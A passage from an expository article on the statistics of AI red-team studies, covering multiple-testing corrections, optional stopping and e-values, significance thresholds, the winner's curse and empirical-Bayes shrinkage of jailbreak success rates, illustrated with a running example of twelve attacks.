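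Controlling the false discovery rate is a milder choice. Yekutieli (2018), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, gives its definition: the expected share of false findings among all the findings a study declares, counted as zero if there are none. Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed it in 1995, along with a procedure for keeping it below a chosen level *q*:

1. Sort the *m* p-values from smallest to largest.
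2. Find the largest rank *k* whose p-value is at most (k/m) × q.
3. Declare the attacks ranked 1 to *k* as findings.

With twelve attacks and *q* = 0.05, the cut-offs are 0.0042, 0.0083, 0.0125 and so on. B passes easily, but A ranks second and its p-value is above the 0.0083 cut-off. If one more attack had also scored 6 out of 20, the third-ranked p-value would be 0.011, below 0.0125, and all three would pass. A's status depends on another attack's score because the procedure limits the share of mistakes in the list, and one mistake is a smaller share of a list with more real findings. At *q* = 0.10, A passes even if no other attack scores 6 out of 20.

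The choice of correction depends on how much harm a false finding would do. One false positive in ten is tolerable in a list of attacks that engineers will examine. That rate is probably too high for an announcement that a particular attack breaks a particular model, so the Bonferroni or Holm correction should be used there.

### Variants and choices that nobody counts

All these corrections depend on how many tests the team ran. Suppose it tries five wordings of a useless attack, each on twenty new requests, and writes up the best. The chance that at least one wording gets 5 or more successes is 20%. If the team does the same for all twelve attacks, it has run sixty tests, and the chance that at least one passes is 93%. A Bonferroni correction for twelve tests would then be too weak, and a reader would have no way of knowing.

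*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) describes how researchers often choose an attack's settings and report the best-case rate. A comparison between two papers can therefore reflect how much each attack was tuned as well as how well it works. Even without tuning, the rate depends on how the attack is run. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on one model with small differences in formatting, filtering and numerical precision, all of which a careful researcher might have chosen, and the success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Removing the system message (the standing instructions to the model) cut it to 47%.

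Analysts also make choices after seeing the data. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, simulated experiments with no real effect in which a researcher could pick between two outcome measures, add participants after a first look, adjust for gender and drop one of three conditions. Each choice alone raised the false-positive rate from 5% to between 8% and 13%, and all four together raised it to 61%. Simmons and colleagues mainly recommended that researchers decide beforehand when to stop collecting data and report every measure and condition.

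In a red-team study, the choice that is easiest to overlook is how to count ambiguous responses. An attack with three clear successes and two doubtful ones in 20 attempts passes the significance threshold if the doubtful ones count, but has a p-value of 0.32 if they don't. A researcher who chooses the counting rule after seeing which attack passes only if the doubtful ones count has effectively run two tests, perhaps without noticing.

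An automatic judge can also break the guarantee even when every analysis choice is fixed. Arawjo simulated studies with no real difference and ran standard tests directly on the judge's scores. For scores on a scale, false positives were often worst when the judge's agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call almost perfect. This is probably because such a judge has little random noise, so a small consistent bias can produce a significant result. For yes-or-no verdicts, better agreement lowered the risk but didn't remove it. Arawjo's remedy is prediction-powered inference, in which people label a random subset of responses, the analyst uses those labels to estimate the judge's average error, and the test accounts for the correction and its uncertainty. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels to do this.

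### Stopping when the result looks good

A tester often watches the successes come in. Suppose the team tests a useless attack with a true rate of 10%, runs the exact test after each request, and stops as soon as the p-value is below 0.05. Any of these is then enough:

- 2 successes within the first 3 requests
- 3 within the first 8
- 4 within the first 14
- 5 within all 20

The attack now passes 9.1% of the time, about twice the 4.3% for a single test at the end. With twelve such attacks, the chance of at least one false finding is 68%. Checking more often raises the false positive rate further. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated a two-group study with no effect and found that checking 100 times against 0.05 gave false positives in 37.6% of studies. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*,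 cite the result that a researcher who keeps collecting data and checking the p-value indefinitely is certain to reject a true null hypothesis.

If the team wants only a few looks at the data, it can plan them and use a stricter threshold at each. With four looks at a threshold of 0.0125 each, the overall chance of a false positive can't exceed 5%. Clinical trials use more refined versions of this method, called group-sequential designs.

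E-values let a team check its results as often as it likes. The method works like a bet. The team starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the attack's true success rate is 20%, against the null rate of 10%. Each success multiplies the stake by 0.20/0.10 = 2, and each failure multiplies it by 0.80/0.90, or about 0.89. If the true rate is 10%, the average multiplier is 0.10 × 2 + 0.90 × (0.80/0.90) = 1, so the bet is fair and the team can't expect to gain, whenever it stops. The chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore declare a finding whenever the stake reaches 20 and keep its false-positive rate to at most 5%. According to *Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping* (2021), this holds even if outside events, such as running out of money, decide when the team stops.

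After A's twenty requests the stake is 2⁶ × 0.89¹⁴ = 12.3, the same as the likelihood ratio from the first section. This is below the required 20, although A passed the ordinary exact test, but the team may keep sending requests. If the twenty-first succeeds, the stake rises to 24.6 and the team can stop. An attack like A takes roughly 70 to 80 requests on average to reach 20, about as many as the fixed test needs for 80% power. An attack like B reaches 20 after five successes in a row. The team has to choose the alternative rate before seeing the data. An alternative rate of 30%, A's observed rate, would have produced a stake of 21.6 after twenty requests, but only by using the same data to choose the rate and to test it.

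Patra and Jha's e-value procedure gave false positives in 2.2% of their simulated studies with 100 looks at the data. Zhou and colleagues apply the method to audits in which a tester chooses each case based on the last one, and they sometimes reached a conclusion after as few as 20 observations. They point out that freely chosen cases can't measure a model's average performance, so their null hypothesis is that the model meets a minimum standard on every sizeable subgroup of cases. A tester who hunts for weak spots can reject that hypothesis, but can't use the same data to report a success rate for ordinary requests.

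### The argument over 0.05

Defenders of thresholds value them as rules for deciding what to do. A red team has to choose which attacks to fix first and which to ignore, and a rule fixed in advance limits how often it will pursue an attack that has no real effect. The rule also stops people from lowering their standards for a result they like. Fisher had a more modest purpose. According to Lew, Fisher used "significant" to mean roughly that a result was worth following up, and he wanted researchers to keep the exact p-value in view. Lew dislikes the usual blend of these two approaches, which treats a single p-value below 0.05 as both a measure of evidence and a final decision.

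Benjamin and colleagues (2018), in *Redefine Statistical Significance*, accept thresholds but argue that 0.05 is too lenient for claims of new discoveries. They propose 0.005 and would call results between the two "suggestive". By their calculation, a two-sided p-value of 0.05 means that the data are at most about three times as likely under a real effect as under none, while 0.005 corresponds to a factor of 14 to 26. Their argument also depends on how rare real effects are. If, as assumed earlier, one attack in ten has a true success rate of 20% and the rest do nothing, a threshold of 0.05 requires 5 successes out of 20, and 51% of the attacks that pass are useless. A threshold of 0.005 requires 7 successes and lowers that share to 20%. A, with a p-value of 0.011, would then be suggestive, which seems about right given what the team knows.

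The stricter threshold reduces power from 37% to 9% for an attack like A. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that studies would need about 70% more data to keep their power at 80%, and they think the larger samples are worthwhile because fewer researchers would build on false results. Lakens and colleagues (2018), in *Justify Your Alpha*, reply that no single threshold suits every study and that researchers should choose one by weighing the consequences of each error, then explain the choice. For example, if a red team is screening attacks, and a false alarm leads only to another forty requests while a missed attack reaches the public, requiring 4 successes is sensible because it raises power from 37% to 59%. A public claim that a rival's model is unsafe calls for a stricter rule.

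In *Abandon Statistical Significance* (2019), McShane and colleagues propose dropping thresholds and treating the p-value as a continuous measure, to be weighed alongside the study's design, data quality and the plausibility of the effect. The American Statistical Association's 2016 statement on p-values, which Lew reproduces, warns against basing conclusions only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. In 2021, a task force convened by the association's president affirmed that significance tests are valid when researchers apply and interpret them properly.

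For small red-team studies, Lakens and colleagues seem to have the better case, and an honest count of tests matters more than the choice between 0.05 and 0.005. Requiring 7 successes cuts the chance of at least one false finding among twelve useless attacks from 41% to 3%, but if the team tried five wordings of each attack without reporting them, the chance rises to 13%.

### What red-team papers test

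The best recent count of how many papers use statistical tests covers AI benchmarks in general. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmark papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The rate for red-team papers may be higher or lower. The *GuidedBench* review of 37 jailbreak papers focused on how they judged success. Beyer and colleagues calculate that, with public datasets alone, key results in a 2024 paper by Guan and colleagues would have been inconclusive at the 0.05 level.

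Some recent papers report success rates without claiming statistical significance. Nguyen and colleagues say this explicitly about their eight attacks on 50 requests. *PACE* (2026), on a defence for AI agents that use tools, specifies McNemar's test with Holm's correction but presents its rates as descriptive. This is reasonable with small samples, though readers may still rank the attacks by the reported rates.

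Other papers report significance tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. Pratap and colleagues use Wilson intervals and chi-square tests, a large-sample method, and say they don't adjust for the 30 combinations of model and defence. The largest increase they found was from 24% to 38%, for one defence on Microsoft's Phi-4. That difference has a p-value of about 0.03 under their test, but one or two of 30 such tests would be expected to fall below 0.05 even if none of the defences had any effect. Their test also assumes the two sets of results are independent, although each model faced the same 100 prompts, so McNemar's test would have been the natural choice. They did fix their predictions for each defence before looking at the data, which makes the overall pattern more convincing than that one result.

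*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports p-values below 0.001 against every baseline method on all six of its measures. The tests compare repeated runs, so chance variation between runs is an unlikely explanation for the differences. They don't show whether the advantage would hold on other models or other harms.

In some studies the effects, like B's, are so large that the choice of correction hardly matters. *EvoSafeHarness* found a significant reduction in 13 of 15 combinations. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) used exact McNemar tests on 100 prompts per comparison. Nine of its ten main contrasts had p-values of 0.00001 or less, and the tenth had no successes to compare.

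The most careful analysis plans come from neighbouring fields. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026), on the security of AI-written code, decided in advance which 18 comparisons to make and that differences under 3 percentage points would not matter in practice. It also applied Holm's correction. A pilot run showed that the study had 80% power only for differences of 5.6 points or more. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), on models that give in when users push back, publicly registered four pairwise tests and four models before the study and labelled the models it added later as exploratory. A red team with twelve attacks could likewise register the three or four it most wants to make claims about and report the others without judging their significance.

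## Why the rates that pass a threshold are too high

A team can follow every rule in the last section and still report success rates that are too high. Suppose it tests only Attack A, on twenty requests, and fixes the threshold of 5 successes beforehand. If A's true success rate is 20%, it succeeds 4 times on average. Only 37% of such studies pass the threshold, and those average 5.9 successes, a rate of 29%. Every study that passes overstates A's rate, because 5 successes out of twenty is already 25%.

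This bias is called the winner's curse, and it can occur without anyone making a mistake. Across all studies, the observed rate is right on average because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. But the threshold excludes every sample in which A's rate came out low or exactly right, leaving only overestimates. Reporting A's rate whether or not it passed would avoid this bias.

The size of a passing rate is also a poor guide to whether the attack works. When a useless attack with a true rate of 10% passes by luck, its measured rate averages 27%, nearly as high as A's 29%.

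### The exaggeration ratio

In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) measure this inflation with the exaggeration ratio, which is the average size of the estimates that pass the threshold divided by the true size. For a red-team study, the sensible size to use is the gain over the baseline. A's true gain is 10 percentage points, and the studies of A that pass show an average gain of 19 points, so the ratio is 1.9. The table repeats this calculation for other thresholds and includes, for comparison, an attack that truly succeeds half the time.

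| Successes required out of 20 | Power if the true rate is 20% | Average passing rate | Exaggeration of the gain | Average passing rate if the true rate is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59% | 26% | 1.6 | 50% |
| 5 | 37% | 29% | 1.9 | 50% |
| 6 | 20% | 33% | 2.3 | 51% |
| 7 | 9% | 38% | 2.8 | 51% |

A stricter threshold lets in fewer false findings but exaggerates the true ones more. Requiring 7 successes instead of 5 raises the average success rate among passing results from 29% to 38% for an attack like A. The average hardly changes for the attack with a true rate of 50%, because that attack nearly always passes and has few low results for the threshold to remove. The same is true of Attack B, which had 18 successes.

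*Why Most Discovered True Associations Are Inflated* (Ioannidis, 2008) argues that this kind of inflation requires both a threshold that a result must cross to count as a discovery and too little power to cross it reliably. Ioannidis simulated medical comparisons with a true odds ratio of 1.25 (the odds of exposure in one group divided by the odds in the other). The median odds ratio among significant results was 1.29 with 1,000 people per group, 1.60 with 250, and 2.73 with 50.

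More requests reduce the exaggeration. With the 78 requests needed for 80% power, the average rate in A's passing studies is about 21.5%, an exaggeration ratio of 1.15. Gelman and Carlin get 1.12 at 80% power for normally distributed estimates, and they say exaggeration becomes serious when power is below 50%.

The team needs a value for the true effect to calculate the ratio, and Gelman and Carlin insist that this value come from outside the study. Their example is a paper that found 56% girls among the first-born children of the most attractive parents and 48% among those of other parents, with a p-value of 0.015. Earlier research suggests that real differences of this kind are well under 1 percentage point. Even if the true difference were a full point, a significant result from a study of that size would overstate it eightfold on average and would have the wrong sign about one time in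 five.

Using the study's own estimate hides the problem. If the team assumes the true rate is A's observed 30%, the test appears to have 76% power and a ratio of only 1.2, but if the true rate is 15%, the ratio is 3.6. Rates for similar attacks on similar models are a better basis for the assumed rate, and the next section uses them to correct the estimate.

The same error can make a follow-up study too small. A team that believes A's 30% success rate would calculate that testing 25 new requests and requiring 6 successes gives about 80% power to confirm the result. At A's true rate of 20%, the power is only 38%, so the follow-up will probably fail to confirm an attack that works.

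Large replication projects in psychology have found smaller effects than the original studies. Altoè, Bertoldo and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis*, cite one in which the original effects averaged 0.403 and the replications 0.197. They attribute only part of the drop to the winner's curse, because flexible analysis also inflates original results.

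*Statistically significant results from low-power analyses* (2026) cautions that the usual definition of the ratio averages absolute values, so noise in either direction makes an effect look larger even when nobody filters for significance. At 10% power, the ratio is about 3.5 with the filter and 1.4 without it. The figures for A avoid this problem because they count only gains and the unfiltered average gain is exactly 10 points.

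### What van Zwet and Cator proved

Most of the evidence above comes from simulation. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (van Zwet and Cator, 2020) proves that the bias among results that pass a threshold is always positive if the estimates are right on average and follow a bell curve with a known standard error. It also proves that this bias grows with the standard error and the strictness of the threshold, and shrinks as the true effect grows.

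The bias relative to the true effect depends only on the threshold and the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the true effect divided by its standard error. At a given threshold, a higher ratio means more power, so the relative bias always falls as power rises. Van Zwet and Cator therefore warn that lowering the significance level to make research more reproducible may backfire by making the winner's curse worse. Corrections for multiple tests also make it worse. Bonferroni's correction for twelve attacks requires 7 successes, and in the table A passes least often at that threshold and looks best when it does.

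Confidence intervals are also less reliable among studies that pass a threshold. Van Zwet and Cator prove that when power is below about 50%, a 95% interval contains the true value in fewer than 95% of significant studies. The same pattern appears in counts out of twenty, although these only roughly follow a bell curve. The Wilson interval contains A's true rate in 96% of all studies, but in 91% of those that pass with 5 or more successes and only 63% of those that pass with 7 or more. The exact interval, which is wider, contains it in 97% of studies that pass with 5 or more and 88% of those that pass with 7 or more.

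Stopping early can inflate a rate in the same way. Ioannidis notes that clinical trials that end early because an interim result crossed a strict threshold overstate their effects, even when the treatment works. Tests that use e-values have the same weakness, since a test that stops after five straight successes gives an observed rate of 100%. Ioannidis also notes that a well-powered study that crosses its threshold only at the last look slightly understates the effect.

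### The best of twelve

A team can also skip the threshold and lead with whichever attack scored highest. If each of the twelve attacks has a true success rate of 10% and their results are independent, the highest observed rate averages 22%.

Now suppose that one of the twelve has a true rate of 20% and the other eleven are useless. The highest score averages 25%, but the attack that earns it is the real one only 41% of the time, if the team breaks ties at random. The average true rate of the top-scoring attack is therefore about 14%. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate three quantities that are easy to confuse here:

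- The global winner's curse is the observed maximum minus the true maximum, or 25 − 20 = 5 points.
- The selective winner's curse is the observed maximum minus the true rate of the attack the team chose, or 25 − 14 = 11 points.
- Regret is the true maximum minus the true rate of the chosen attack, or 20 − 14 = 6 points.

The selective curse equals the global curse plus regret. A team needs to remove the selective curse to predict how the chosen attack will perform next month, and the global curse to estimate how bad its worst attack is. Regret depends only on which attack the team picked, not on the reported rate.

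Automated search repeats this selection many times. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyses systems that test changes to themselves and keep those that measure as improvements. Suppose a change lowers true performance by one standard deviation of the measurement noise. It will still look like an improvement 16% of the time, and when it does, the measurement overstates its effect by about 1.5 standard deviations on average. A program that revises an attack and keeps each version that scores higher selects its results the same way.

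### The strongest attack is what a defender needs to know

Security researchers reasonably object that an attacker needs only one attack that works, so a defender should focus on the strongest attack. Averaging it with eleven weak ones would be misleading.

For many defenders, the highest true success rate among the attacks is the right quantity to estimate. But the highest observed rate overstates it, by 5 points in the last example and by 12 when all the attacks are useless. In the example with one real attack, a useless one scored highest 59% of the time, and engineers who patched against it would not have fixed the real one. The highest observed rate can also understate the risk, since attackers may have a better attack than any of the twelve the team tried.

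*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, by Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, measures what a single best rate leaves out. They ran two attack families on 100 HarmBench requests under every combination of a few settings and recorded which requests succeeded under each combination.

| Attack family and model | Configurations | Best | Mean | Requests broken by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
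| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 16% | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 52% | 7% | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 17% | 3% | 43% |
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 9 | 69% | 40% | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 75% | 52% | 93% |

A paper that reported only the 81% would overstate the typical configuration's success rate by a factor of five. It would also understate the total, because every request succeeded with at least one of the 36 configurations. Maple and colleagues propose publishing the mean and the total alongside the best rate, which takes little extra work because anyone who picked the best configuration has already run the others.

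Most of the gap between 81% and 16% comes from real differences between configurations, not from the winner's curse. With 100 requests, the standard deviation of a rate near 80% is about 4 points. The second-best configuration scored 80%, so if the two are equally good, picking the higher one adds perhaps 2 points. The 81% may be close to that configuration's true rate and still be a poor estimate of the others' rates.

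The mean and the total also have problems. The mean depends on which configurations the researchers chose to include. On Mistral-7B, 15 of the 36 broke no requests, and without them the mean would be 27%. The total gives every request 36 attempts, so a fair comparison requires 36 attempts at the plain request too. The judge's false positives also accumulate over those attempts. If the judge made independent errors at a rate of 1%, 36 useless configurations would appear to break about 30% of requests. That matters little for a total of 100%, but it could account for a good part of Llama's 43%.

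### Correcting the rate of a chosen attack

Several methods correct the rate of an attack that the team chose for its high score, and each has a cost.

Sample splitting is the simplest correction. The team picks the winning attack using half of the requests and estimates its rate on the other half. The estimate has no winner's curse because those requests weren't used to make the choice. However, with fewer requests for each step, the team is less likely to pick the best attack and the estimate is noisier. In the example with one real attack among twelve, choosing on ten requests instead of twenty lowers the chance of picking the real one from 41% to 29%. If the team picks it, the standard deviation of its estimated rate is 12.6 percentage points with ten requests, compared with 8.9 with all twenty.

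Cross-fitting recovers some of the lost data. The team swaps the halves, repeats the procedure and averages the two estimates. But the team may pick a different attack from each half, and then the average doesn't describe either attack. Berman and colleagues also found that in small samples, the resulting confidence intervals can contain the true value less often than they should.

A more elaborate version repeats the split many times. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, used this approach on prompts that an automatic search had tuned for eleven open-weight models on a benchmark of maths and law questions. Their method, SIREN, requires the team to finish the search and freeze a shortlist before evaluating it on separate questions. They report that the best observed score was 1 to 3 points too high on average, and up to 5.2 points too high in one group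 of settings.

Those figures overstate the winner's curse. SIREN averages the shortlisted prompts, weighted by their scores, instead of picking a single winner. At the setting in the main experiments, a prompt that scores 10 points higher gets only about 11% more weight. The reference value is therefore close to the average of the shortlist, and the best prompt really is better than that average. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the differences mix estimation error with differences between reporting rules. A fairer comparison is with another method they tried, which picks a single winner in each split and scores it on held-out questions. Compared with that method's estimate, the best observed score was 0.7 to 0.9 points too high on average.

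Conditional inference instead uses all the data and corrects for the selection. It finds the true rates that would make the observed score likely among the studies that would have selected this attack. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) develops such intervals and estimates for the best of several options, and the same idea works for a threshold. When the true rate is about 21.5%, studies with at least 5 successes out of 20 average 6 successes, so A's corrected estimate is about 21.5% instead of 30%.

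That is very close to A's true 20%, but partly by luck. The same method would give an estimate of 0% for an attack that scored 5 and about 31% for one that scored 7. A's 95% interval also widens, from 12%–54% to 1%–54%. It now includes the 10% baseline, so it can't confirm what the original test found. Including the baseline is reasonable, because a useless attack that passes the threshold scores 6 or more about a quarter of the time.

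When the top two attacks are nearly tied, the interval for the best one can become infinitely long. Andrews and colleagues therefore also offer a hybrid, which limits the length by using a wider interval that is valid for all the attacks at once. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) proposes another interval that adapts to the amount of selection bias. It allows any dependence between the attacks' results, so it suits attacks tested on the same requests.

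The bootstrap estimates the size of the bias and subtracts it. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, designed a version for AI leaderboards:

1. Draw a random sample of *m* tasks, with replacement, from the *N* tasks in the benchmark, where *m* is smaller than *N*.
2. Rank the models on that sample and find the winner.
3. Subtract the winner's score on all *N* tasks from its score on the sample.
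4. Repeat thousands of times and average the differences.
5. Multiply by √(m/N), because the smaller samples are noisier than the full benchmark, and subtract the result from the leader's published score.

Each sample keeps all the models' results on a task together, so the method allows for models that tend to fail on the same tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software-engineering tasks, the correction lowers the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, 7 of them by less than the 0.9-point correction. Xu and colleagues checked the method by ranking models on half of the tasks and rescoring them on the other half. Averaged over 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the error in the leader's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

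The main drawback is that no known rule for choosing *m* comes with a guarantee. Berman and colleagues found that small values of *m* can overcorrect, making the winner look worse than it is. The supporting theory also applies to large benchmarks and treats close competitors as exactly tied, so it offers little assurance for a study with twenty requests.

Xu and colleagues also give a rule for choosing enough tasks to keep the inflation small. For twelve useless attacks with a baseline of 10% and independent results, it would take about 600 requests per attack to keep the inflation of the highest score below 2 percentage points.

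Berman and colleagues compared these methods in simulations with two options and 20 to 100 observations in total, and no method was best throughout. When the options were tied, cross-fitting removed the bias best. When one was clearly better, the uncorrected score was the best estimate, because there was little bias to remove and every correction added noise. For success-or-failure data, sample splitting and the hybrid method gave intervals that were too narrow in the smallest samples. Empirical likelihood gave the safest interval. It keeps the possible true values that fit the data well enough, and adjusts its cut-off when the top options are close.

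In the running example, B's 90% needs no correction because no other attack comes near it. A's rate does, and the sensible correction depends on what the team can still do. The bootstrap and conditional inference for the best of several attacks both require the results of the competing attacks, so neither the team nor its readers can apply them properly if the team discarded nine of the twelve score sheets. An estimate on fresh requests stays valid regardless of how many attacks the team tried or whether it kept their results.

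## Shrinking a success rate toward those of similar attacks

To correct Attack A's 30% by shrinkage, the team has to describe how similar attacks usually perform, whereas conditional inference requires a description of how the team selected A. If most attacks do little better than asking directly, part of a 30% score on twenty requests is probably luck. The size of that part depends on how much true success rates vary between attacks, which the team can estimate.

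### Updating a prior on twenty requests

The usual prior for a success rate is a beta distribution. It has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and gives each possible rate *p* a plausibility proportional to

p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

Its mean is a/(a + b), and it gets narrower as a + b grows. The chance of A's result, 6 successes and 14 failures, is proportional to p^6 × (1 − p)^14. Bayes's rule multiplies the two expressions, so the exponents add:

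p^(a + 6 − 1) × (1 − p)^(b + 14 − 1)

The posterior is another beta distribution, with *a* increased by the number of successes and *b* by the number of failures, so *a* and *b* behave like counts of imaginary successes and failures.

Suppose the team's prior is Beta(2, 18), which has a mean of 10% and counts for as much as 20 requests. After A's 6 successes in 20, the posterior is Beta(8, 32), with a mean of 8/40, or 20%. The middle 95% of it runs from 9% to 34%, compared with 12% to 54% for the exact interval, because the prior adds information. The posterior mean is also a weighted average:

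estimated rate = n/(n + 20) × observed rate + 20/(n + 20) × 10%

With twenty requests, the data and the prior count equally. The same observed rate moves less when it comes from a bigger test.

| Result | Observed rate | Weight on the data | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 33% | 17% |
| 6 of 20 | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| 15 of 50 | 30% | 71% | 24% |
| 60 of 200 | 30% | 91% | 28% |

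The posterior gives a 96% chance that A's true rate is above the 10% baseline. The first section's prior, in which nine attacks in ten matched the baseline exactly, gave only a 58% chance that A has any effect. A beta distribution puts no probability on a rate of exactly 10%, and a true rate of 10.5% counts as an improvement. So the 96% is a poor estimate of the chance that A works at all, although the 20% is a sensible estimate of how often it succeeds.

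### Fitting the prior to the team's own attacks

The nearest source for the Beta(2, 18) prior is the rest of the study. Suppose the ten attacks other than A and B succeeded on 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0 of their twenty requests. Leaving B aside for now, the other eleven attacks have an average success rate of 10%. Their scores vary partly because each attack was tried on only twenty requests and partly because some attacks really are better than others. Only the second kind of variation belongs in the prior.

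Statisticians separate the two with the beta-binomial distribution, which gives the chance of *k* successes in *n* requests when the attack's true rate is itself a draw from the prior:

P(k) = C(n, k) × beta(k + a, n − k + b) / beta(a, b)

Here beta(x, y) stands for the area under the curve p^(x − 1) × (1 − p)^(y − 1) between 0 and 1. Under Beta(2, 18), an attack has a 23% chance of scoring 0 out of 20 and a 2.7% chance of scoring 6. The team can then estimate *a* and *b* by maximum likelihood:

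1. Pick trial values of *a* and *b*.
2. Work out the chance of each attack's score with the formula.
3. Multiply the eleven chances together.
4. Have a computer search for the values that make the product largest.

For these scores, the estimates are about a = 1.8 and b = 16.6, which give a prior with a mean of 10% and the weight of about 18 requests. With this prior, A's estimated success rate is 20%, the same as with Beta(2, 18). Estimating a prior from the data is called empirical Bayes.

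Feng and colleagues warn that fitting a beta distribution directly to observed rates treats each rate as exact, which is a mistake when every rate comes from a few trials. In the example, choosing the beta distribution with the same mean and variance as the eleven observed rates gives a prior worth only 10 requests, because that variance includes sampling noise as well as real variation between attacks. A's estimate is then 23%.

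Eleven attacks still provide little evidence about how much weight the prior should have. The table fixes the prior's mean at 10% and varies its weight. The middle column shows the likelihood of the eleven scores relative to the highest likelihood any weight can give.

| Weight of the prior, in requests | Likelihood relative to the best fit | A's estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.15 | 27% |
| 8 | 0.61 | 24% |
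| 18 | 1.00 | 20% |
| 60 | 0.63 | 15% |
| Unlimited (all eleven rates equal) | 0.25 | 10% |

None of these rows is implausible, and much of the evidence that the rates differ comes from A's own score. A full hierarchical model also places a prior on *a* and *b* and averages A's estimate over their plausible values. Its interval for A is wider because it includes the uncertainty about *a* and *b*. The extra work is worth doing with a dozen attacks but would hardly change the result with a hundred.

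B, which succeeded on 18 of 20 requests, is harder to handle. Including it in the fit gives roughly a = 0.46 and b = 2.0, a prior with the weight of only 2.4 requests. This one strong attack makes the estimated spread of true rates so wide that the prior barely shrinks anything, and A goes back up to 29%. Leaving B out of the fit but still applying Beta(2, 18) to it would lower its estimate from 90% to 50%.

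A mixture of beta distributions avoids both results. Suppose the team's prior gives a weight of 11/12 to Beta(2, 18) and 1/12 to a uniform distribution, which allows for the occasional attack of a different kind. B's score is so improbable under Beta(2, 18) that its estimate, 86%, comes almost entirely from the uniform part. A's score fits Beta(2, 18) well enough, and its estimate is 22%. The team chose those weights by hand, but software can estimate them. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) fit mixtures of one to four beta distributions by maximum likelihood and choose the number with the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises each extra parameter. Here only one attack resembles B, so an automatic fit would have almost no data for estimating the second part of the mixture, and choosing it by hand is defensible.

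### Earlier tests and expert judgement

A team that has tested fewer attacks, or only A, needs a prior from outside the study, ideally one based on earlier results that nobody filtered for success.

Unfiltered sets of results are rare, but van Zwet and Cator compared filtered and unfiltered results in medicine. They plotted more than a million z-values (estimates divided by their standard errors) from papers published between 1976 and 2019, and found a striking shortage between −2 and 2, where results miss the usual significance threshold. For an unfiltered sample, they used 732 z-values from 51 articles in which researchers had tested every candidate predictor separately before keeping the significant ones for a larger model, as is common in medicine. The first tests are mostly free of selection because the selection happens afterwards. In this sample, small values were the most common and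 larger ones were steadily rarer, with no shortage between −2 and 2.

For a red team, the equivalent data are the complete results of an earlier campaign, including the failed attacks. Twelve attacks from last year's test of a similar model would be enough, and the team can fit *a* and *b* to them by the same steps. Success rates from published abstracts would not work, because they already reflect the selective reporting that the prior is supposed to correct for.

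Researchers can fall back on expert judgement to choose a prior. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) discuss this choice in *HiBayES*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute for analysing AI evaluations. They concede that choosing a prior gives researchers some freedom, but argue that the choice is at least written down, so others can criticise it. They also argue that a uniform prior is often hard to defend, because evaluators usually know something about how hard a task is. They recommend using mildly informative priors and checking them by simulating the results they imply.

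A Beta(2, 18) prior implies that one attack in twenty has a true rate above about 23%, and that about 5% of attacks will score 6 or more out of 20. A tester who knows the model can judge whether that is plausible. The prior also implies that about one attack in 19 million will score 18 or more. Anyone who has seen a strong attack would reject that before collecting data, and would add a second component to the prior.

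### What selection does to a shrunk estimate

If true rates really do follow the Beta(2, 18) prior, attacks that score 6 out of 20 have an average true rate of 20%. That average is the same whether the team planned to publish every attack, only those that passed a threshold, or only the best of each dozen, because selecting by score adds no information about an attack whose score is already known.

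| Successes required out of 20 | Share of attacks that pass | Average observed rate | Average true rate | Average shrunk estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 32% | 21.0% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| 5 | 10% | 29.9% | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| 7 | 2.6% | 39.0% | 24.5% | 24.5% |

The observed rates overstate the true ones by more and more, while the shrunk estimates stay right on average at every threshold.

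Van Zwet and Cator prove a version of this for effects that can be positive or negative. They assume that true effects follow a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation τ, and that each estimate *b* has a known standard error *se*. The shrunk estimate is then

b* = b × τ² / (se² + τ²)

Averaged over all studies, the raw estimate overstates the size of the effect by a factor of √(se² + τ²)/τ, and the shrunk estimate understates it by the same factor. In the running example, the standard error of a twenty-request score (se) is about 6.7 points at a 10% rate and the spread of the true rates (τ) is 6.5 points, so the factor would be about 1.4.

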